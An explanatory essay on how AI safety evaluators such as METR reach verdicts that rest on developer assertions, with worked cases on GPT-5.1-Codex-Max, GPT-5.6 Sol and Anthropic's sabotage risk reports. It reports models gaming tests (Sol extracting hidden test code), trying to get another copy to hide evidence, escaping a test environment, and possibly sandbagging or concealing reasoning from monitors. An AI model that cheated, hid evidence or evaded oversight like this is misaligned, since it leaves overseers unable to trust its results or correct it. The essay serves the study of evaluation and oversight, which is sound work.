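# Conditional judgements in AI safety evaluation: verdicts given on stated assumptions

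## What is a conditional judgement about an AI system, and why would an evaluator give one?

A conditional judgement is a verdict or probability that someone gives assuming that certain stated claims are true. For example, a surveyor might call a house sound provided the timbers behind the plaster are dry. AI safety evaluators usually judge frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They assess whether a model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting against the wishes of the people running it.

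The company that trains such a model is its developer. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluator here means an outside body that tests the model or examines the developer's case for its safety. A few evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Others are private, such as Apollo Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI systems acting on their own.

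An overall judgement of an AI system's safety weighs all the available evidence, including how likely the assumptions are to be true. In a conditional judgement, the evaluator takes the assumptions as given and leaves the reader to decide whether they are true. This is sensible when the evaluator has no good way to settle that question, which is usually the case. Only the developer can see much of the evidence about a system's safety, such as training data, internal test results, and logs of what the model does when employees use it.

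### How much of the record an evaluator sees

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about the model, and how much time the evaluator has. It then defines three access levels.

| Access level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What it learns of the developer's own safety tests |
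|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs and read outputs ("black-box" access), including the model's written reasoning and versions without safety training | Assertions about the results |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on new data and see the probabilities behind each word it produces ("grey-box") | A detailed description of the methods |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal states ("white-box") | Full reports and transcripts |

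The right-hand column matters most here. At AL1, the evaluator receives the developer's test results as a claim and has to decide whether to believe it. At AL3, the evaluator can read the documents containing those results line by line. The level of access therefore largely determines how much an evaluator has to assume.

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1, with at least 20 business days of testing, as the minimum under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Actual evaluations have often fallen short of this minimum. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones or repeat the ones that broke. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

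*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluators have no more access than an ordinary user, and that those with more get it under bespoke, confidential contracts. It also lists practical problems, such as very low query limits and providers that swap in a weaker version of the model under heavy load without telling anyone. An evaluator in that position cannot confirm even that it tested the right model, and has to assume that it did.

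Confidentiality leaves a member of the public who reads an evaluation knowing less than the evaluator, who already knows less than the developer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and no conclusions changed. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The terms were better for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because the companies had no right to approve the publication as a whole. They could still redact facts about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing fact was highly relevant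 to its conclusions. They could also drop out silently partway through.

Access is improving. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first evaluations from inside a developer's offices. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, even on site. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised independent evaluators employee-like access, but most outside evaluation still consists of testing a model through a remote interface.

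Full access reduces the need for conditional judgements but may not remove it. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) credits the depth of access in the four-company exercise with letting it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose suggest that as access deepens, the assumptions get fewer and easier to believe, but some always remain. At the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they assume that the parts they sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At the third, which Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult at best in January 2026, auditors would see everything but would still assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

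### Four kinds of assumption

A stated assumption is a claim that the evaluator writes down and treats as true in making the judgement, whether or not anyone has checked it. METR's reports contain examples of four kinds.

The simplest kind of assumption is a fact that the developer asserts. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR relied on assurances from OpenAI. One was that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. METR said it had not verified this. If the assertion were false, a chain of thought with no sign of misaligned reasoning would be much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

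Another kind of condition concerns a future capability or event. The same report looked six months ahead using METR's measure of a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and considered anything under 20 hours too short for the catastrophes it was studying. These conclusions were conditional on no major breakthroughs in the meantime, which METR could not have checked when it wrote the report, however much access it had.

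Evaluators also assume that safeguards are in place. OpenAI told METR that Codex-Max could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. This is also a developer's assertion, but it belongs in a separate category because safeguards can lapse. A true statement about how OpenAI trained a model stays true, but a statement about oversight may be accurate on the day of the report and out of date a month later, while the verdict is still in circulation.

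The last kind is a choice about how to analyse the data, and it doesn't involve anyone withholding information. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR got three different time horizons from the same test runs, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

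A conclusion depends on an assumption if it would change were the assumption false. The same assumption can matter in one evaluation and not in another, as METR's treatment of cheating shows. For Codex-Max, counting the cheating runs as successes moved the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which did not change METR's verdict. For Sol, the choice of how to count them made so much difference that METR did not treat any of the three numbers as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. That seems reasonable, but it replaces an assumption about how to count the cheating runs with some reliance on the developer's own figures.

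### From a conditional figure to an overall one

Elementary probability theory connects the two sorts of judgement. Let H be the harm in question and A the assumption, and write P(H|A) for the probability of H given that A is true. The law of total probability is then:

P(H) = P(H|A)P(A) + P(H|not A)P(not A)

The overall probability of harm is the probability of harm if the assumption holds, multiplied by the chance that it holds, plus the probability of harm if the assumption fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails. This law of total probability is true because any harm must occur with the assumption either true or false, but not both.

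Suppose an evaluator finds that the risk is 1% if the assumption holds and 20% if it fails. A reader who is 90% sure of the assumption should estimate the overall risk at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A reader who is only 60% sure should estimate it at 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%. Both can accept the evaluator's conditional figure of 1%, even though they differ on how likely the assumption is to hold.

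Most of the first reader's 2.9% comes from the case that reader thinks unlikely, in which the assumption fails. A small doubt about an assumption can therefore add more to the overall risk than everything the evaluator measured. To get the overall risk below 2%, a reader would have to be about 95% sure that the assumption holds. The calculation also needs the risk if the assumption fails, here 20%, which a conditional verdict does not supply on its own. If that risk were 2% instead, the two readers would arrive at 1.1% and 1.4%, and their disagreement about the assumption would hardly matter.

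Forecasters use the same formula to revise their own estimates. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first gives an event a rough probability of 10%, then estimates it again assuming that a related event does or doesn't happen, and ends up at 13%.

An evaluator would stop at P(H|A) mainly because it has evidence for that number and not for the others. METR can measure how a model does on software tasks, but it has no comparable way of measuring how likely OpenAI's account of its own training is to be accurate. A regulator with the power to demand documents may be much better placed to estimate P(A), and can do so without repeating the tests. If a fact later comes out that bears only on the assumption, P(H|A) stays the same and only P(A) changes. A less comfortable reason is probably that a low P(A) in print would read as an accusation.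 METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, which affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

Evaluators sometimes give a conditional judgement because the evidence does not exist yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a draft safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a company called RobotCorp. At the draft stage, an assessor could show only that the top claim would follow if the assumptions were true and the evidence turned out to be satisfactory. This check is useful because an argument that fails even on its own assumptions needs no further testing.

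### The case for declaring assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued clearly in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that evaluators and developers should put all this in writing. They start from the usual procedure. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design proxies for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, the developer infers that the model is safe. That inference holds only if the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, failure at the proxy implies failure at the real task, and the evaluators have tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear before the dangerous abilities do, and early enough for someone to catch them.

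The assumption that evaluators tried hard enough has the best evidence against it. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), recounts how GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The model is old, but the reasoning applies generally. A test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but failing it doesn't set a firm upper limit.

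Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about justifying the assumptions for misuse by people, since evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. They see no current way to justify the assumptions for AI systems acting on their own. They want regulation to make developers publish their assumptions with reasons, to have outside experts review the reasons, and to halt development where the reasons are inadequate. They want the assumptions for high-risk systems to hold with very high probability, but think many of them cannot be well justified today. Anyone who accepts both points is committed to stopping a good deal of frontier AI development, though someone who rejects that conclusion could still want developers to publish their assumptions.

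The list of assumptions is the part that has made progress. The European Commission (2025) published the EU's Code of Practice in July of that year as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must explain why a model's risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that justification "would no longer hold", and what they assume about how people will use the model. Another measure requires them to give the assumptions behind their estimates of when they will reach the next tier of risk (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text). Developers send their model reports to the EU's AI Office, whereas Barnett and Thiergart had asked for publication.

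Developers do not always state the assumptions behind their safety cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy 50% on this point because the developer acknowledged that its safety cases needed many assumptions but did not spell them out.

Outsiders have begun to review the assumptions on a small scale. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers wrote three "counter-cases" against parts of a Google DeepMind argument that its conclusion depended on. One of their complaints was that the company had not ruled out that its model was deliberately underperforming on the tests. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require independent audits of large developers from January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. But the audits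 check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so they could well miss an assumption that a company never wrote down.

The halt has less support. Signatories of the EU Code promise to go ahead only if a model's risks are acceptable, but they judge that themselves. Brundage and colleagues make the milder suggestion that every audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

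## How does an evaluator judge a model on facts it cannot check?

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 combined measurements with claims that only OpenAI could confirm. METR assessed whether the model, or anything OpenAI might build in the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, which could set off very rapid and poorly controlled progress. It also assessed the risk of "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets the resources it needs to run without human help and evades attempts to shut it down. METR did not assess the model's alignment (whether its aims match those of the people running it) or its usefulness to criminals.

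### From test scores to a verdict

METR ran the model on 170 software tasks. It knew roughly how long each would take a skilled person, mostly because it had paid people to do them. It then fitted a curve to the results. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the curve gives the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

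Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives one half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes. The interval is wide largely because the estimate depends on which tasks are used. But changing the tasks would have shifted both models' scores in much the same way, so METR could be more confident that Codex-Max was a modest improvement on GPT-5 than it could be in either score.

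METR then checked whether it might have underrated the model. Dropping seven tasks that seemed broken raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Dropping them and counting cheating as success raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. The model did worse when run as an agent with OpenAI's own software than with METR's. METR also calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best real model on each task would have a time horizon of about 10 hours, so the tests could have registered a much better model than Codex-Max.

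METR could do all of that itself, but it had to ask OpenAI about other possible errors. It published the assumptions it needed next to a summary of OpenAI's assertions. The right-hand column here adds what would go wrong if each assumption were false.

| What METR needed to be true | What OpenAI asserted | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or mislead the evaluation | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The score may be too low, and innocent-looking reasoning means little |
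| The model is not suddenly much better at deliberate underperformance or tampering | Its capabilities fit the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume | The model could fool METR and leave no trace |
| METR's results match what OpenAI's researchers have seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence against the core results and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI may have a much stronger version in-house |
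| The model has no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage safety, security or evidence-gathering at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | Even a fairly weak model could do damage |
| The assumptions behind METR's forecast are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The forecast may be too low |

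METR took all of these statements as true without verifying them. The last row requires the most trust from readers, who must rely on METR's interpretation of information that only METR and OpenAI have seen. METR's forecast allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had models as good as Codex-Max in-house 60 days before Codex-Max's release. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI gave it any information, then received information that made it more confident in the forecast but that it could not publish.

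Some of METR's own checks also depended on the assertions. To see whether the model was underperforming on purpose, METR examined 81 transcripts in which its chain of thought was visible. Staff read 30 of them, and an automated monitor screened the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, so it was decent at detecting this behaviour when the model wrote it down. But the search's reliability depends on the assertion in the first row, and METR conceded that its evidence here was weak.

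To get its forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, METR resampled its data many times. Each time, it estimated Codex-Max's time horizon and how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past few years, and projected forward. It then took the value that 97.5% of the projections fell below. METR thought most reasonable versions of the method would give less than 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its upper bound.

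METR still had to explain why a model with a 20-hour time horizon would be safe, and for this it relied on judgement. To become ten times faster, people would have to finish their work in a tenth of the time. METR reckoned that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting an AI's code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. If so, people who still have to review the code cannot become ten times faster, however quickly the AI writes it. Rogue replication would require an agent to hide from the police and work reliably in messy conditions, where AI agents had generally done worse than on benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

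METR concluded that OpenAI's agents posed a very low risk of an AI takeover over the next six months if progress stayed on trend. This judgement is conditional on OpenAI's assertions being true and on no breakthrough arriving. OpenAI would probably see a breakthrough coming before METR did, and METR said it hoped to work with developers to catch breakthroughs early.

### How the forecast turned out

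OpenAI's public models stayed well under the ceiling. METR later measured GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, released between December 2025 and March 2026, at 5.5 to 7 hours each.

METR changed its tests in January, so the comparison is not quite like for like. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, on which GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer than before and Codex-Max's rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to just under four hours. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion would put it near 20 hours, so the later models were even further below it than in the raw numbers. Progress also looked faster on the new suite, with time horizons since 2023 doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

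Anthropic's models came closer to the ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes, and one passed it. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. These results don't count against the forecast, because it was about OpenAI. But as a limit on AI in general, 13 hours 25 minutes would have been wrong by April, at least on the raw numbers.

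The forecast's success is only modest evidence for the method. A ceiling set at the 97.5th percentile should hold 39 times out of 40 if the method works as intended, but a worse method could easily produce a ceiling that holds once. METR also meant the ceiling to cover models that OpenAI had built but not released, and the published figures include none of those. In early May, METR also had no figure for GPT-5.5, which had been released. An AI-generated news item credited to Smith gives GPT-5.4 5.7 hours on METR's usual count and about 13 hours if cheating counts as success. The source is weak, but the higher figure would put GPT-5.4 almost exactly at the original ceiling.

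### The assurance checklist

METR got OpenAI's assertions by sending it an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that an evaluator asks a developer to confirm or deny, with reasons. METR had first used one for GPT-5. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers summer 2025, says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reprints the checklist that METR sent to Anthropic, but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish. A risk report is a developer's argument about how much risk its models pose and why, and this one covered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR chose ten assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing, meaning that its conclusion would change if they were false. They guard against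 several different mistakes.

An evaluator can easily underestimate a model by testing a weakened version, or by not knowing how to get the best out of a good one. Under the checklist, the developer therefore has to confirm that it did not train the model in a way that would quietly reduce the relevant abilities. It also has to confirm that METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company, and that it has not withheld any tool or setting that unlocks further abilities. Another item covers surprising innovations, such as a scratchpad shared by many copies of the model, which might let them do things together that a single copy in a test could not.

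A second mistake is to trust a clean chain of thought too much. METR might be reading a tidied summary when it thinks it has the original. Developers might have rewarded the model for reasoning that people approved of, or penalised it for reasoning about deception, and either could teach it to write innocent-looking reasoning while still being deceptive. The model might also do much of its thinking in the calculations between words, which nobody can read. The checklist includes an assumption that rules out each of these possibilities, and a request for the developer to confirm that this model's reasoning has been no less legible or faithful in practice than that of other language models.

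The model might also be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer has to confirm that it never saw this at any point in training, including in earlier versions, because a model that seemed to stop sandbagging may only have got better at hiding it. The developer must also have been running monitoring that should have caught sandbagging, since a company that never looked could truthfully say it had seen none.

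The checklist has two catch-all items, in case METR has asked the wrong questions. The developer confirms that it knows of no special reason why the test results would mislead, and that it has not withheld anything its researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. These items are probably more important than they look, because a developer could otherwise keep quiet about an awkward fact without putting anything false in writing.

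Much of the checklist is about what the developer knows or has observed, which limits what METR can learn from a "yes". A company can answer honestly and still be wrong if nobody there has checked.

### An answer that changed

This seems to be what happened with one of Anthropic's answers. The checklist included the assumption that training had not directly penalised the model for writing about scheming, deception or other misaligned behaviour in its chain of thought. Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

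The error affected one of Anthropic's main arguments, which was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and would have to work out any plan to conceal its motives without writing anything down. METR replied that a model might keep quiet about bad motives by something like instinct, or because training had taught it to, and thought this especially plausible if there had been pressure on the chain of thought. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm. The overall verdict therefore did not depend on the assumption, though a verdict on a more capable model could well depend on it.

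METR found the problem by asking a follow-up question. It asked for more information on five subjects, and the other four also show how much an outside evaluator depends on the developer.

- METR asked how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate, and Anthropic shared some evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of bad behaviour, but concluded that the examples were too unlike what Anthropic was monitoring for.
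- It asked about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic had done about it. Anthropic again shared evidence.
- It asked how Anthropic had calculated the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between models. Anthropic explained its method in stages, but METR could not directly verify the figures.
- It asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic said its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no complaints of non-compliance to do with sabotage risks.

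At least one of five answers changed when METR pressed. Five answers are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the change is a reason to allow time for follow-up questions. The Anthropic review ran from 20 August to 28 October. In the Codex-Max evaluation, METR sent the checklist on 5 November, received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November, and gave OpenAI a draft of its report on 14 November. In between, OpenAI warned METR of a bug that might have affected its results, and METR had to rerun tests. METR describes no follow-up questions or interviews there. If one of OpenAI's answers had contained a mistake like Anthropic's, METR would have had little chance of finding it.

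OpenAI, like Anthropic, turned out to have been wrong about its own training. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, although its policy was to avoid this. Its analyses showed no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models' reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI did not name GPT-5.1-Codex-Max among these models, so as far as outsiders know, the assertion METR relied on in November still holds.

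Redwood Research saw an early draft of the disclosure, and OpenAI changed it in response to the most important criticisms. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that outsiders should hold AI companies accountable for having adequate evidence for their claims. Both episodes support this. METR learned more by asking Anthropic for the details than it would have by asking whether Anthropic was sure.

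### Asking the employees

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing Anthropic employees. After reading the answers, METR asked permission to hold structured interviews with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal messaging system for volunteers who knew the subject. METR could then privately contact the volunteers and other employees to arrange one-to-one conversations.

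The design is sensible because, if a company has misrepresented something, an employee who doesn't know the official answer may well contradict it without meaning to. The private contact also means the company need not know which volunteers METR has spoken to. But METR had done only one interview when it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between what that employee believed and what Anthropic had told METR.

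One interview is weak evidence. Suppose that one in ten of the relevant employees knows an answer is wrong and would say so. A single interview would miss the error nine times out of ten, and ten interviews would all miss it about a third of the time. The real odds may be worse, because people who volunteer to talk about their employer's safety work may not be typical, and only a handful of engineers may know about a particular training run.

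Interviews are more likely to reveal that a company is hiding something than that it has made an honest mistake. If everyone at Anthropic believed that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible, METR could have interviewed twenty people and heard the same wrong answer from all of them. To find the mistake, someone had to examine how the training had worked.

METR had also asked Anthropic to share the completed checklist inside the company, so that employees could read the company's answers and object. This could reach many more people than METR could interview, including an engineer who happens to know about an odd training run. But it conflicts slightly with the interviews, because anyone who has read the answers can no longer give an independent account of the facts. An evaluator who wants both checks would do best to hold the interviews first.

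### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trouble with cheating

By the time METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could no longer rely on its own tests, because they were running out of difficult tasks. In February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

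This makes the scores of the best models sensitive to choices that hardly matter for weaker ones. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by making the curves too shallow, and some of its estimates fell by up to 20%. METR also found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out publicly available tasks cut the figure from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. One possible explanation was that Anthropic had trained the model on those tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not, so the measurement came to rely partly on the developer's assurance. METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the relevant tasks, and it suspected that the drop just showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

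Sol's cheating made this problem much worse. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR's result for Sol therefore depended on how it treated cheating. It was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with cheating left out, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success.

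Each figure rests on a different assumption about what a cheating attempt reveals. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not do the task honestly, when it may just have taken an available short cut. Counting it as a success treats finding a hole in the test as equal to doing the work. Leaving it out assumes that the remaining attempts are a fair sample, which they were not, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting confidence interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

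Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual count, 11.3 hours, would make Sol roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and put it behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other two counts would put it far ahead of both. Against the 20-hour upper bound that METR used in November, Sol would pass on the usual count and fail on the other two. METR had no good way to tell which count was right.

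METR was right not to publish 11.3 hours as its finding, even though its standard method gives that figure. An evaluator trying to put an upper limit on danger should be wary of a rule that lowers a model's score whenever it cheats, because the models that cheat most could then look safest. But the higher figures, 71 and 270 hours, are no better as upper limits, because both extrapolate a curve far beyond its last data point, and METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. METR also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have changed all three results.

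METR instead based its verdict on the long-term trend and on OpenAI's other benchmark scores. It judged from these that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, and so did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR presumably reasoned that the best existing models had not automated AI research, so a similar model would not either.

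The trend is the less useful of the two supports, because it is a guide to typical new models but cannot show that this particular model is typical. If Sol had been the breakthrough that METR set aside in its November forecast, the trend would have looked the same until someone measured Sol properly. METR therefore had to rely mostly on the benchmark scores to rule out a breakthrough, and those scores came from OpenAI. The conclusion is believable, but it depends more on the developer than the Codex-Max verdict did, because METR at least had a time horizon it trusted for Codex-Max.

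METR was also somewhat reassured by incidents OpenAI had shared in which Sol misbehaved and tried to conceal it, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch these incidents, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring.

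This argument has some merit, since a company that finds and reports embarrassing incidents is at least looking for them. But it is impossible to tell from the incidents OpenAI caught how many it missed, and a model that already tries to hide evidence may sometimes succeed. METR acknowledged that an evaluator testing a model before release cannot check whether models are just getting better at evading the monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

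METR has since asked for that kind of evidence. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to analyse their internal incidents, including whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. It also recommends that they examine whether the AI agents they use internally could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI is speeding up their own research.

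## What does a reviewer's agreement mean when it has seen mainly the developer's case?

METR relied on OpenAI for some of the facts about Codex-Max and Sol, but made its own arguments about those models. When METR reviews a risk report, the developer has already written the argument and METR decides how far to accept it. Someone building an independent case chooses which harms to consider, which evidence to collect and how much is enough. A reviewer can object to the developer's choices, but has to start from them.

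Reviewers who have seen mainly the developer's case can spot bad reasoning on the page more easily than a fact the developer left out. This limits how much their agreement should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a model's risk is low, and expects the reviewer to agree 95% of the time when it is. If the reviewer would also agree 50% of the time when the risk was high, agreement should raise the reader's confidence only to 88%. If the reviewer would agree 10% of the time when the risk was high, agreement should raise it to 97%. The published verdict would look the same in both cases, so the reader has to consider how the reviewer reached it.

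### How METR graded Anthropic's first risk report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's review, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

The report covered nine ways a model could cause disaster, such as by poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic also made the general claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

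METR gave each claim three separate ratings. "Adequacy of information" meant that Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and left no gaps that it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" meant that the reasoning supported the claim and that Anthropic was no more confident than it should have been. "Agreement" meant that METR thought the claim had strong support, in the report or elsewhere, so METR could agree with a claim that Anthropic had argued badly.

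METR also graded its objections. It called an issue minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, and critical if it was likely to. A significant issue cast real doubt on a particular claim but did not change the main conclusion.

METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two: that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It listed nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. One significant issue was that a model might hide bad motives by instinct. Another was that Anthropic might have underrated "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. The conclusion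 might depend on this, because current models might be able to do either if the company took no precautions. METR still thought the risk low, partly because earlier models had given no cause for alarm.

An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them by revising its report or explaining itself to METR. This improved the report, but it also meant that the published ratings applied to a case METR had helped to improve. For its next two reviews, METR published one version on the original report and another on the revised report, so readers could see what had changed.

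### When the conclusion is better than the argument

In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and expected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. It had also found 19 cheating runs while measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

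METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. Public use is good evidence about what a model can do, and about misbehaviour common enough for users to notice. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a model behaves well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. It also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

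Some of METR's other reasons were not public. It put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic, and the private answers led it to drop or downgrade several objections. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In one answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the others. METR labelled the objections it dropped because of private answers as resolved by private correspondence, so readers can at least see that the published report would not have satisfied it on those points.

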